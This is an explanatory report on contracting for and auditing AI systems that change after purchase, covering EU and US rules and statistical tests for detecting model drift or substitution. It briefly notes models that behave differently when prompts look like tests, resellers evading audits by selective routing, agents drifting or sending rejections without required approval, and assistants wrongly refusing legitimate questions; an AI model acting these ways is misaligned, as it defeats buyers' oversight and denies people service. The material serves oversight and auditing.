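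The Act adds an exemption for systems that keep learning after sale. Changes don't count as a substantial modification if the provider determined them in advance, assessed them and recorded them in the technical documentation. This resembles the FDA's plan, except that the FDA reviews the plan before the manufacturer can use it. Under the EU Act, as under the contract clauses, the providers of most stand-alone high-risk systems assess their own plans. An independent body is more likely to be involved when the AI is part of a regulated product such as a medical device.

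Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, discusses a retailer that buys a system for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs. The retailer's staff start using it to evaluate existing employees for promotion, give it attendance records and performance reviews, and add a feature that analyses applicants' videos. He thinks this is likely a substantial modification because the purpose, data and functions have all changed.

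Schnurr's other versions of the case are harder. The retailer might use the unmodified system for every job it advertises. It might retrain the system on the latest twelve months of applications, which could shift the results for different demographic groups. It might change the scoring weights through a settings page that the vendor provides. Or the vendor might replace the underlying language model, with a large effect on accuracy. Schnurr thinks the answer often depends on what the provider foresaw in the first assessment, which gives providers a "strategic choice" about how broadly to write it.

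If the retailer itself makes a substantial modification, it legally becomes the provider and has to carry out the new assessment. The original vendor must then cooperate by supplying information and reasonable technical access. The retailer could take on a provider's duties without realising it by changing a setting, so its contract should state which settings the vendor's assessment covers.

A new assessment need not repeat everything. Schnurr cites the European Commission's guide to product rules, under which a manufacturer need not redo tests on aspects that a modification doesn't affect. This makes sense for a machine with separate parts, but it is harder to apply to a language model, because retraining it to write better summaries may also change how it ranks applicants.

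An update can also cause harm outside the product that the provider assessed. In another of Schnurr's cases, a hospital uses one system to score patients' risk before surgery and another to watch for deterioration afterwards. The second system's alarm settings depend partly on the first system's scores. The first vendor recalibrates its model on newer patients, and the update improves accuracy for the elderly and falls within its change plan. But the scores now mean something slightly different, so the unchanged alarm system may go off too late or too often. Both vendors could be compliant. Only the hospital sees how the systems fit together, and it would need notice from the first vendor and a test of both systems together.

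Testing an update can raise the same problem as releasing it. The Act exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. High-risk systems have a separate procedure for that, with its own safeguards. If a vendor quietly tries a new ranking model on 2% of real applicants, a regulator could treat the trial as research or as the use of a modified system. The second reading seems better, because the trial affects those applicants' chances of an interview.

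### Agents that learn or gain tools

The Act's definition works best when a system changes at a known moment and someone can compare the new version with the previous one. AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks through other software, often don't change that way.

Suppose an employer uses a recruitment agent that keeps notes on which candidates managers hired. After six months, the notes lead the agent to favour graduates of three universities. The weights are the same and nobody has released an update, so it is hard to say who modified the system, or when. If the provider foresaw the notes and tested how far they could shift the rankings, the exemption for planned changes might apply. If it wrote only that the agent "adapts to user preferences", it hasn't set any limits on how the rankings can change.

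Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, call this runtime behavioural drift. They conclude that a high-risk agent whose drift nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements. This strong conclusion follows fairly directly from the structure of the Act, because a provider that can't trace how its system has changed can't show that the changes stayed within its assessment. It does not rule out agents that keep good logs, save dated copies of their memory and work within fixed limits.

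New tools can change what an agent does even when the model stays the same. An agent might begin by ranking job applications for a manager to read. If someone in the personnel department then connects it to the company's email, it can send rejections by itself, and mistakes that the manager used to catch now reach the applicants. The new connection looks like a substantial modification unless the provider's assessment covered it. An employer can make such changes easier to spot by listing the permitted tools in its specification and requiring a signature for each new one.

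General-purpose agents fit the Act even less well, because they usually have no high-risk assessment as a baseline. The Act covers a company that gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose, for example by turning a chatbot into a recruitment tool. But an office agent with access to personnel files might start comparing job candidates as part of a larger task, without anyone choosing that purpose. Schnurr considers the provision poorly suited to this case and asks the Commission to clarify who would be responsible.

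He also wants the Commission to publish examples of changes that do and don't count, and to keep routine updates outside the definition. His paper comes from CERRE, a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, which would benefit from a narrow definition. But he recognises the weakness of excluding routine updates and suggests checking periodically whether small updates have together become a substantial modification. Without that check, a system could lose 0.4 percentage points of accuracy in each of twelve monthly updates and fall from 96% to about 91%, although no single update looked important. The check would add costs, as he notes, but comparing the system once a year with the version originally assessed would be much cheaper than twelve new assessments.

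### When the EU rules start to apply

The EU's high-risk rules don't apply yet because the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, the rules apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, including medical devices.

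Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the new regulation clarifies the scope of the grace period for older systems. In general, the high-risk rules will apply to a system that was on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The Act's recitals treat such a change as equivalent to a substantial modification. An employer that buys a ranking system in 2027 could therefore use it for years before an update brings it under those rules. This gives vendors a reason to describe big updates as small ones. Systems for public authorities have a final compliance deadline, which the original Act set at August 2030.

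The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for the technical standards on high-risk systems, and by October 2026 they had published only one, on quality management. The Commission's guidelines on substantial modification were also still pending in June 2026. A vendor that signs a five-year contract today therefore has to guess how regulators will classify most of its updates, and the contract should say who pays for a new assessment if the guess is wrong.

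### Security authorisation for cloud services

A US agency that uses an AI model through the cloud generally needs a security authorisation for the service. FedRAMP, the federal programme for these authorisations, lets agencies reuse one another's security reviews. It traditionally required cloud providers to request approval before making a significant change, meaning one likely to have a real effect on the system's security.

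In 2025, FedRAMP introduced a faster approach based on notice. Providers don't have to give special notice of routine work such as patching. They report moderate changes, which FedRAMP calls "adaptive", within 10 business days of finishing them. For a "transformative" change, they must give notice both 30 and 10 business days before starting, and let agencies opt out where feasible. A change to the service's overall security level still needs a new assessment.

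In FedRAMP's examples, adding a model to an already authorised AI service is an adaptive change, as long as federal data doesn't go to a new service. Adding an AI feature that handles federal data in a new way, such as by training on it, is a transformative change. This division is reasonable for security, because a new model on the same servers may expose no more data than the old one did.

An agency can hear about a new model after its staff have started using it. A benefits assistant's rate of wrong answers could also rise from 4% to 9% without affecting the security of anyone's data. FedRAMP authorisation covers security, so a current authorisation does not prove that the assistant still works.

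### The Pentagon's software pathway

The US Defense Department buys most of its custom software through its Software Acquisition Pathway, which was designed for frequent releases. A programme office first writes plans for testing, security and support, then develops and delivers the software in repeated cycles. In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) examined whether the department's rules cover what such an office should do when the software contains a model that changes.

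They compared two imaginary programmes, an AI system that combines radar, camera images and intelligence reports to recommend targets to a human operator, and a conventional program that calculates fuel-efficient flight routes. They took both through the pathway's planning phase and judged whether the rules gave explicit, partial or no practical guidance on each of data, testing, cybersecurity, management after delivery, and human oversight. The flight planner served as a control, since a gap that affected both programmes would be a general weakness of the pathway rather than a problem with AI.

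The rules gave explicit guidance for the targeting system only on testing, and the useful detail on testing was in supplementary documents. Guidance in the other four areas was partial. The ordinary rules were generally sufficient for the flight planner.

The most relevant gap is in management after delivery. Memorandum M-25-22 supports performance standards for new versions, but Lugo and Davis found no standard threshold for deciding when declining performance requires retraining or a new authorisation. They warn of "procedural flattening", in which a programme office treats an important model change as an ordinary software update. A retrained targeting model might run without errors and pass every check on its connections to other systems, but be worse at telling a military truck from a civilian one. Ordinary release checks wouldn't catch that unless somebody had added a test for it.

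They also found no clear requirement to link each release to the exact data, weights and settings behind it. Without that record, an office that discovers a bad update may be unable to find the cause of the problem or return to a version it knows worked.

Lugo and Davis studied the department's rules, not how real programmes behave, and a single analyst made all the judgments, so another expert might have rated some areas differently. The findings may also apply less to the department's general office chatbots, which it buys as commercial services. A capable programme office may already write its own triggers, but Lugo and Davis argue that an office has to know to ask for them, and that good practice then stays inside that office. They propose a separate branch of the pathway for AI, with plans that must define the triggers for monitoring, retraining, rollback and reauthorisation.

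### Legal reviews of weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states that study, develop, acquire or adopt a new weapon to determine whether its use would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The United States hasn't ratified the protocol but reviews weapons under its own policy. The article doesn't specify when a modified weapon becomes new, but the International Committee of the Red Cross has advised since 2006 that states should also review weapons they modify after an earlier review. That advice is easy to follow when engineers fit a larger warhead but harder when a vendor retrains a model that identifies targets, because the weapon looks the same and the lawyers may never hear about the change. The lawfulness of such a weapon can depend on how reliably it distinguishes soldiers from civilians, so a retrained model should at least go back to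 the lawyers with fresh test results. To make that possible, the state needs a contract that obliges the vendor to report the retraining.

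## How can a buyer tell that a system's behaviour has changed?

A buyer can check for changes itself, without relying on the vendor to report them, by sending the system the same prompts over time and comparing the answers. It usually has to do this without access to the weights, the system prompt or the servers. Because the answers vary even when the system has not changed, the buyer needs a way to tell a real change from ordinary variation.

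### Two versions of GPT-4

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of OpenAI's GPT-4 on the same questions and found large changes that were easy to misread. The share of opinion-poll questions the model answered fell from 97.6% to 22.1%. Its accuracy in judging whether numbers were prime fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, about what guessing would achieve. The share of its programs that ran and passed their tests without editing fell from 52% to 10%.

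The programming score fell because the June version put formatting marks around its code, which display it neatly in a chat window but stop it from running. When Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, 70% of the June programs passed, against 52% in March. The newer model was better at programming, but a company that fed its answers straight into other software would have seen the failure rate rise from about half to nine in ten.

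The prime-number result was also misleading at first. In the original version of the study, every number on the test was prime, and Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported a fall in accuracy from 97.6% to 2.4%. A critical article, *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, added 500 numbers that were not prime and found that the March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite", so neither was working out whether the numbers were prime. Chen and colleagues later used an equal mix of prime and composite numbers. The March version still scored 84%, probably because their composite numbers included easy ones, such as even numbers, which the critics had left out.

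A buyer can make the same mistake. If a city tests its benefits assistant only with questions from eligible people, an assistant that tells everyone they are eligible will score 100%.

The critics distinguished a model's capability from its behaviour, and argued that only the behaviour had clearly changed. This correction is fair, but a buyer pays for the behaviour, and the critics accepted that such a change can break a product built on the model.

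The study also shows how to allow for ordinary variation. When Chen and colleagues ran the March version of an older model, GPT-3.5, twice on the opinion poll, 2.8% of its answers changed. Two runs of the June version differed on 7.0% of answers. Between the March and June versions, 27% of answers changed, far more than between two runs of either version.

### Model Equality Testing

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) turns this comparison into a formal statistical test that a buyer can run on ordinary text without a list of correct answers.

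1. The buyer chooses about 25 prompts and collects ten answers to each from the service, which makes 250 answers.
2. It collects another 250 from a reference. For an open-weight model, this can be a copy that the buyer runs itself. For a closed model, the buyer can use answers that it saved from the same service on the day of acceptance.
3. It measures the distance between the two sets. To do this, it lines up pairs of answers to the same prompt and counts the positions at which they have the same character.
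4. It works out how large a distance chance alone would produce. It mixes all 500 answers together, deals them into two random groups, measures the distance again, and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. If fewer than 5% of the random groupings give a distance as large as the real one, the buyer concludes that the service and the reference differ.

The distance is the average similarity among the old answers, plus the average similarity among the new ones, minus twice the average similarity between old and new answers. Suppose two old answers to the same prompt match at 60% of positions on average, and so do two new answers, but an old and a new answer match at only 50%. The distance is then 0.6 + 0.6 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.2. If the system had not changed, all three averages would be about the same and the distance would be close to zero.

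In simulations with a 5% false-alarm rate, the test typically caught a real change about three times in four (median power 77.4%). The changes included compressing a model to make it cheaper to run and adding a hidden watermark to its text.

Gao and colleagues then tried the test on the market. In summer 2024 they checked 31 endpoints, the addresses at which companies serve a model, for four of Meta's open-weight Llama models. They used a stricter 1% false-alarm rate and accepted two levels of numerical precision as genuine. Eleven of the 31 endpoints failed. One company's version of a small Llama model was about as far from Meta's original as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model. The test could not identify the cause, which might have been compression, a different setting or a bug. (Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine companies in the survey, and all its endpoints passed.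 The paper discloses the connection.)

The buyer of a closed model has no independent copy to test against, so it can only compare the service's current answers with its earlier ones. If the buyer saved no answers at acceptance and the developer has since retired the old snapshot, the buyer can't make that comparison.

### Cheaper tests for any change

Newer methods are cheap enough to run every hour. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes one that uses the probabilities a model calculates before it picks each token (a word or part of a word). Some services return these probabilities on request. The buyer sends a single letter, "x", asks for one token back and records the probabilities of the likeliest candidates. These probabilities vary slightly even when the model has not changed, partly because servers process requests in different batches,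 so the buyer compares averages and again uses random regrouping to allow for chance. In laboratory tests, the method could detect a single step of further training.

Chauvin and colleagues followed 189 endpoints for more than four months. To limit false alarms, they counted only jumps of at least 12 standard deviations above an endpoint's recent average. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them to open-weight models, but had no way to confirm most of them. When they asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two said they could not share details.

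Only 23% of the reachable endpoints returned probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a later method that needs only the text a model returns. It relies on the temperature setting, which controls how randomly the model chooses each token. At zero, the model should always pick the most likely token. For a few prompts, however, two tokens are almost exactly tied, and the model sometimes picks one and sometimes the other until a tiny change to the model breaks the tie.

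A buyer can check for changes using "border inputs", which are prompts that get different answers when repeated. To find them, the buyer sends many very short prompts three times each and keeps those whose answers differ. It then records 50 answers to each of five such prompts, and collects three more for each at every later check. If a prompt that used to get two different answers now gets only one, the model may have changed. When the two answers are equally likely, three answers will match by chance a quarter of the time, so a match on one prompt is weak evidence. All five prompts would each give three matching answers by chance in only about one in 1,000 checks.

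Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched a public notice from Together AI, which had redirected a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters. A customer who had missed the notice could have learned of the switch from a test that costs a few dollars a year.

These methods are good at detecting changes but provide poor evidence of harm, because they can react to a new chip or a software upgrade that makes no difference to the buyer's work. They also need a programming interface, but *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) points out that outside auditors typically have only a fixed user-facing interface and cannot control how the model samples its answers.

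### Detecting a substituted model

A buyer may suspect that a reseller or integrator is charging for one model and supplying a cheaper one. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to identify a model from its answers to simple prompts. When asked to choose a number at random, for example, a model tends to pick certain numbers more often, and those numbers differ between models. The method sends five such multiple-choice prompts 50 times each and compares the answers with 1,000 stored answers per prompt from a trusted source. It then combines the five results so that one very clear difference can outweigh four unclear ones.

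Miao and colleagues tested all 240 ways of substituting one of 16 current models for another and detected most of them easily, even when both models came from the same developer. But their test also gave false alarms when they served the correct model and changed only its settings. They tried 26 changes, including adding a system prompt and asking for a different answer format. With OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, each of the larger changes, such as a new persona, made the correct model fail all 100 audits. An integrator's product nearly always has its own system prompt, so a buyer should compare the product's answers with its earlier answers, not with the bare model's.

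The method can also estimate what share of requests goes to a substitute. In simulations of an even split between two models, the typical error was about 6 percentage points with 50 answers per prompt and 3 points with 200. This could help a buyer whose contract allows a weaker model on, say, 10% of requests at busy times, though 3 points is a large error for such a limit. The method would not detect the model switches in Claude Fable 5, because a request to pick a number would never trigger the classifier.

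*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) also looks at false suspicion. Its test flagged a different model 78% of the time and a small temperature change only 8% of the time. But it flagged 61% of cases in which the model stayed the same and only its reasoning effort changed between minimum and high. A customer who noticed a difference after Anthropic lowered the default effort in its coding tool could therefore have wrongly accused the company of swapping the model.

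Small substitutions are harder to find. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, is designed to catch a provider that sends perhaps one request in ten to a cheaper model. The auditor runs its own copy of the promised model and calculates how unlikely each answer would be from that copy. It then adjusts for anything that shifts all the answers together, such as a different temperature, and counts the answers that remain very unlikely. The method usually worked well, but it completely missed a 10% substitution in one of the 16 combinations of model and test conditions. In that case, the substitute was the previous release of the same model, running on the developer's own platform. The method also works only for models whose weights the auditor can download.

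The accuracy figures below come from different experiments, so they don't rank the methods.

| Method | What the buyer needs | Size of one check | Reported cost | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | Text, and reference answers | About 250 answers from each side | Less than $1 per audit | Median power of 77.4% at a 5% false-alarm rate |
| Token probabilities | An endpoint that returns them | About ten one-token requests per sample | $0.14 a year for hourly checks | Ranks a changed model above an unchanged one about 92% of the time |
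| Border inputs | Text, and control of the temperature | 15 requests | About $2.20 a year for hourly checks | Ranks a changed model above an unchanged one about 90% of the time |
| Multiple-choice habits | Text, and stored answers from a trusted source | 250 requests | $0.003 to $0.048 per audit | More than 99.5% correct decisions for four models studied closely |
| API-TAIL | Text, and the claimed model's weights | 200 requests | Less than $0.16, plus 2 to 8 minutes on a graphics chip | Catches a 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings; at most 6.9% false alarms |

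### Drift in agents

An AI agent can go wrong through a series of steps that each look reasonable. *SafetyDrift* (2026) gives the example of an agent asked to summarise customer feedback and share it with a team. The agent starts by searching the customer records but may end up sending private data to people who shouldn't have it. The paper's method uses the steps taken so far to estimate how likely the task is to end in a violation. It caught 94.7% of violations, on average 3.7 steps in advance, with a false-positive rate of 11.8%.

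That false-positive rate would be a problem in an office where violations are rare. If 10 of 1,000 tasks would end in a violation and the rates apply to whole tasks, the monitor would catch nine or ten of them and wrongly flag about 117 others, so only about one alarm in 13 would be real. The buyer could use the alarms to pause a task for a quick check, but it would be unwise to count them as breaches.

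Slow drift over months is a different problem, and there is less evidence on it. *Recursive Governance* (2026) reports a simulation in which a monitor compared the behaviour of each of 17 agents with its normal range. The monitor flagged all seven agents that had been artificially changed and none of the other ten. But the changed agents were 3.3 to 8.3 times over the threshold, so the result doesn't show whether the monitor would detect an agent that shifts a little every week.

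A buyer can test more directly whether an agent's memory has changed its behaviour by running the same tasks with the current memory and with a copy saved at acceptance. If a recruitment agent ranks the same 200 applications differently with the two memories, but repeated runs with the same memory mostly agree, the memory is the likely cause. The saved copies would also help provide the traceability that Nannini and colleagues think EU law requires of high-risk agents.

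### How many prompts a limit requires

A buyer needs enough prompts to show that a particular behaviour has got worse. Suppose the city's benefits assistant wrongly refused 2% of legitimate questions at acceptance, and the city wants to know whether an update has raised this to 4%. The city chooses a 5% significance level, which gives it a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none. It also chooses 80% power, which gives it an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it has happened.

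The usual formula for the number of prompts per version is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two refusal rates, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level and 0.84 to the 80% power. With rates of 0.02 and 0.04, this comes to about 7.85 × 0.058 / 0.0004, or roughly 1,140 prompts for each version. With only 200 per version, the city would miss the doubling about four times in five.

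The number of test prompts a buyer needs depends heavily on the size of the change. Detecting a rise in the failure rate from 2% to 6% takes about 370 prompts per version, while detecting a rise from 2% to 3% takes about 3,800. A small buyer may therefore be unable to enforce a contract that sets very fine limits on rare failures.

The prompts should also differ from one another. If the city asks 114 questions ten times each, it gets much less information than it would from 1,140 different questions, because an assistant that refuses a question once will probably refuse it again. Running the test costs little. Most of the work is writing 1,140 realistic questions that the assistant ought to answer, and real questions from residents, with personal details removed, are a good source.

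### False alarms from repeated tests

A buyer that tests every week at 5% significance will probably get a false alarm within a year, even if the system never changes. Each test has a 95% chance of not raising one, so if the tests are independent, the chance of getting through 52 weeks without a false alarm is 0.95 to the power of 52, or about 7%. On average, the buyer would get between two and three a year. A vendor that has had to investigate several false alarms will probably take the next complaint less seriously.

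The simplest remedy is to make each test stricter. The city could divide its 5% threshold by 52 and test each week at about 0.1%, which keeps the chance of any false alarm in the year at or below 5%, even if the tests aren't independent. However, the stricter threshold would require about 2,500 prompts per version every week instead of 1,140.

Sequential testing avoids much of this burden by carrying evidence forward from week to week. Suppose the contract limits wrongful refusals to 2% and the city wants to detect a rate of 4%. The city starts with a score of 1. After each wrongful refusal it multiplies the score by 2, because a wrongful refusal is twice as likely at 4% as at 2%. After each proper answer it multiplies the score by 0.96/0.98, or about 0.98. It raises an alarm if the score reaches 20.

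If the true rate is 2%, the average multiplier is 0.02 × 2 + 0.98 × (0.96/0.98) = 1, so the score has no tendency to grow. By a theorem in probability, the chance that it ever reaches 20 is then at most one in 20, or 5%, however often the city checks. Statisticians call such a method "anytime-valid". If the true rate is 4%, the score tends to grow and reaches 20 after about 400 prompts on average, or about four weeks at 100 prompts a week.

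This version is slow to detect a change that comes late. After six months without a change, the score would typically be so low that if refusals then doubled, the alarm would take nearly another six months to go off. A variant called the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, fixes this by resetting the score to 1 whenever it falls below 1. This makes occasional false alarms inevitable in the long run, so the city chooses how often it can tolerate them. If it raises the threshold to 100 and keeps sending 100 prompts a week, it can expect a false alarm about once every three or four years, and would detect a rise to 4% in about five weeks.

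Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, recommends this kind of monitoring for refusals, false statements and fairness, and says the main trade-off is between false alarms and delay in detecting a change. Xie also warns that real conversations aren't independent, since users adapt to earlier answers. The simple calculations above are therefore more reliable for a fixed set of test prompts than for live traffic.

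### A change is not necessarily a breach

A change in a system's answers, even one the buyer is certain of, is not a breach unless the contract makes it one. Alenezi (2026), in *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems*, suggests writing the specification for an AI system as a set of test cases, a way to score them and a threshold for each score. The system then complies as long as it meets every threshold, even if the wording of its answers has changed completely.

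The distance between two sets of answers is a weak guide to compliance. Gao and colleagues found that it explained only about 39% of the variation in accuracy differences on a programming test. Overall accuracy can also hide changes that matter. Between March and June 2023, 12.2% of GPT-4's answers on a medical exam changed, but its score fell by only about four points because the newer version corrected some old mistakes while making new ones. A hospital that cares about particular kinds of mistake, such as wrong drug doses, needs a separate threshold for them.

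Testing against a fixed limit takes fewer prompts than comparing two versions, because the limit has no sampling error. If the contract allows 2% wrongful refusals, the city could send 500 prompts and treat 16 or more wrongful refusals as evidence of a breach. A system that wrongly refuses exactly 2% of prompts would reach 16 by chance about 5% of the time, and one that wrongly refuses 4% would reach it about 85% of the time.

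This rule gives the vendor the benefit of the doubt, which seems right when the buyer wants compensation. At acceptance, the buyer may want the benefit of the doubt instead. To have less than a 5% chance of accepting a system that refuses 4% of questions, the city should accept a system only if it refuses 12 or fewer out of 500. A system that refuses only 2% would fail this test about one time in five, so the vendor will want the right to a second test with new questions. The contract should state both numbers and who decides whether a refusal was wrongful.

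Drift can also cause an unaltered system to fall below the contract's standard, as Alenezi points out. If residents start asking about a new benefit, the assistant may give many wrong answers while passing every test for a changed model, because those tests reuse the same old prompts. The buyer needs to add recent questions to its accuracy test and score them separately from the old ones, so that it can tell where accuracy has fallen.

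A buyer can sensibly run a cheap change detector every day, and the full accuracy test on a regular schedule and after any alarm. An alarm may be useful even if the accuracy test finds nothing wrong, because if the contract requires notice of a new model, an unexplained jump gives the buyer good reason to ask whether there is one. The absence of an alarm is only weak evidence that nothing has changed. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which applied Model Equality Testing to unofficial resellers, warns that a passed test does not certify that the seller is supplying the right model, because the test covers only the answers in the sample.

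### The buyer's own test set

A federal agency with GSA's clause in its contract has the right to run its own benchmarks, and other buyers can negotiate for that right. How much buyers learn from the benchmarks depends on how they design them.

The questions should be private, because a vendor could train its model on them. A dishonest reseller could also recognise them and send only those to the advertised model. Miao and colleagues list such selective routing among the problems their method has not solved. An account that sends the letter "x" every hour is particularly easy to recognise. The buyer can make its tests less conspicuous by mixing them with ordinary work and varying when it sends them. Some models also behave differently when a prompt looks like a test, so the prompts should look like real requests.

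The buyer should run the tests through the production service, with the same kind of account, sales channel and settings as its staff use. It is better to test from several accounts, because a test from one separate account could easily have missed Anthropic's routing fault of August 2025, which affected users unevenly.

The tests should also match the buyer's tasks. Between March and June 2023, GPT-4 got much worse at following some formatting instructions, but its score on questions that required several searches rose from 1.2% to 37.8%. A general benchmark that averages such results might show almost no change. In the survey of Llama endpoints, tests with programming and general instructions found more failures than a test with passages from Wikipedia. For the benefits assistant, the best test is a large sample of residents' questions, plus some questions that check for faults a factual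 test would miss, such as flattery.

A buyer that claims a breach will probably have to show the vendor some of the questions the system failed, and can't use them as a secret test afterwards. The buyer should therefore keep a second set in reserve, written in the same way and scored on the same day as the first, to check whether a repair has improved the system or only its answers to the questions the vendor has seen.

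## Who can see whether the agreed limits are kept in use?

A contract may limit what staff ask an AI system, what they do with its answers, and which tools an agent uses unsupervised. A buyer can't check these limits with test prompts, which show only how the system answers the buyer's own questions. Checking them requires records of real use, and several organisations each hold part of those records.

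Suppose the city's benefits assistant may recommend refusing a claim only if a qualified caseworker reviews the recommendation. To check one refusal, an auditor needs the assistant's recommendation and evidence of the caseworker's review. The recommendation is on the supplier's servers and the evidence of review is in the city's case files, so neither side can tell from its own records whether the limit was followed.

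### Who holds which records

A developer that runs the model receives every prompt and can record the account, the model version and any alert from a classifier. It can look for forbidden content and suspicious patterns, such as thousands of near-identical requests from one account. It usually can't tell who typed a prompt or what happened after the answer.

A cloud provider that hosts the model has the account, billing and network records, and sometimes the prompts, so it can check where data went and which accounts had access. An integrator knows more about the system's purpose, because it writes the system prompt, manages the log-ins and connects the documents and tools. It can see, for example, that somebody has connected a recruitment agent to the company's email.

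Only the agency knows what its staff did with an answer, and even its own records need interpretation. A box marked "reviewed" is weak evidence of review if the same caseworker ticked 200 of them in an hour, so the time of each tick is equally important evidence.

GSA's March 2026 draft gave the government ownership of its prompts and the system's outputs, including logs and metadata. It excluded purely technical data, such as token counts and processing times, that revealed nothing about government use. The final definition of outputs also excludes "technical system-level generated information", according to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. A vendor could argue that this phrase covers the record of which model version handled a request, which an agency needs after a suspicious change. An agency should therefore list that record in its order.

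Owning a log is also of little use to an agency without a copy of it. The March draft required the contractor to delete government data when the contract ended, unless the government directed otherwise. It also required tools for exporting that data, including conversation histories, in open formats. An agency that forgets to export its logs before the contract ends could lose the evidence it needs for a dispute.

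### Confidentiality against enforcement

Vendors enforce their usage policies partly by having staff read suspicious prompts. A classifier can flag a question about explosives, but someone has to read the conversation, and perhaps ask the customer, to find out whether the person asking trains bomb-disposal teams.

GSA's March draft would have made it difficult for a vendor to see whether the agreed limits were kept. It required "eyes off" handling of government data, which restricted human review to what was "strictly necessary" to provide the system or respond to incidents. Enforcing the vendor's own policy was not a permitted reason. The contractor also had to log and justify each instance of human access and let the government see the log.

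A vendor would probably have struggled to argue that a violation of its policies was an "incident" under the draft's reporting duty. The draft took its definition of "incident" from a federal security statute, which includes violations of "acceptable use policies", but that phrase normally means an organisation's rules for its own computers. The draft also ranked GSA's clause above the vendor's policies.

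In June, GSA replaced the general standard with specific controls. PilieroMazza reports that these included encryption that makes data unreadable to the contractor's staff, and audit logs that track activity without displaying government data. A reviewer at the developer might then see that an account triggered the weapons classifier 40 times in one day, but not what its users had asked.

Will reports that the final clause lets companies providing hosting, technical support, security, maintenance and similar services access government data "only to the extent necessary" to perform the contract. A developer could probably justify reading prompts to stop an attack on its servers. It would have more trouble justifying a check on whether an agency had followed the developer's usage policy, because it can perform the contract without one. Will doesn't mention the words "eyes off" or the June list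 of technical controls, so the parties would need to check their own contract for both.

The final clause also defines "government usage context" as records that exist because the government used the model and that reveal how the government works or support a material inference about its nonpublic activities. A set of records can qualify even if no single record reveals anything. This affects enforcement because developers also look for misuse in patterns of traffic. A sudden rise in questions about one country, for instance, could suggest what an agency is preparing to do.

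An agency's prompts may contain tax records or details of an investigation, which it can't let a private company's staff browse. But if confidentiality rules stop the developer from reading a flagged conversation, it has to either ignore the alert or restrict a customer that may have done nothing wrong.

One compromise is for the developer's classifiers to keep running while the agency's own staff read the flagged conversations and report their conclusions. If an agency sends a million requests a month and the classifiers flag 0.2% of them, staff would spend about 100 hours a month reading at three minutes each. The compromise fails in the most serious case, when the agency's leaders have themselves approved the forbidden use. An outside inspector with a security clearance would be a better check, but both sides would have to agree on one before they sign the contract.

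The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement told GSA that integrators can't stop developers from having staff review content. An integrator could promise an agency confidentiality while the developer's standard terms allow the developer to keep and read prompts. The agency should ask for written proof that the developer has changed those settings for the account in question.

### Where the model runs

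The way a buyer runs the model largely determines who can check its use.

| Arrangement | Who normally holds the prompts and answers | What the developer can check | What the buyer can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's own cloud service | The vendor, and the buyer if it exports them | Content and patterns of use, as far as the contract allows | Its own users and decisions, plus whatever logs the vendor supplies |
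| Integrator's platform | The integrator, and often the developer or a cloud company | Requests from the integrator's account, often without knowing which customer sent them | Whatever the integrator records and agrees to share |
| Isolated network | The buyer, or a contractor on the network | Very little, unless its staff work on the network or the buyer sends reports | Nearly everything it chooses to log |
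| Downloaded open weights | Whoever runs the model | Nothing after the download | Everything it chooses to log, if it runs the model itself |

Governments use isolated networks, which have no connection to the internet, for classified work. A developer can install its classifiers on such a network, but the alerts stay inside it. OpenAI says it can use its own safeguards to verify that the limits in its Pentagon contract are kept, but on an isolated network that would depend on who receives the alerts. Isolation does help with change control, because a new model arrives only when somebody brings it in.

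When a system runs on an isolated network or has open weights, the buyer gets the fullest records and the developer gets almost none. This suits a buyer that mainly wants to know whether its system still works, but it is much less reassuring to anyone who wants a check on the buyer.

An integrator's platform is probably the hardest arrangement to check. The law firm Ward & Berry's *Navigating the GSA's Proposed AI Procurement Clause* points out that main contractors typically cannot see into or control the companies further down the chain. The developer may see 50 customers' requests arriving through one account. If one customer is misusing the model, the developer needs the integrator's help to find out which.

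### What an agent's log can prove

An agent acts through other software, so its use leaves better evidence than a conversation does. A good log records each tool the agent called, the data it sent, the result, the time, and the name of anyone who approved the step. Suppose a contract lets a recruitment agent rank applications but requires a manager to approve every rejection. If the log shows that the agent sent 30 rejection emails without approval, the employer has clear evidence of a breach, whatever the reason.

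GSA's March draft asked for more than a list of actions. If a system used reasoning, retrieval or agents, it had to summarise its intermediate steps between the input and the output. At a minimum, the summary had to cover:

- the processing actions and decision points
- which model the system had chosen for the request, and why
- how it had retrieved information, with links to the sources and the relevant excerpts

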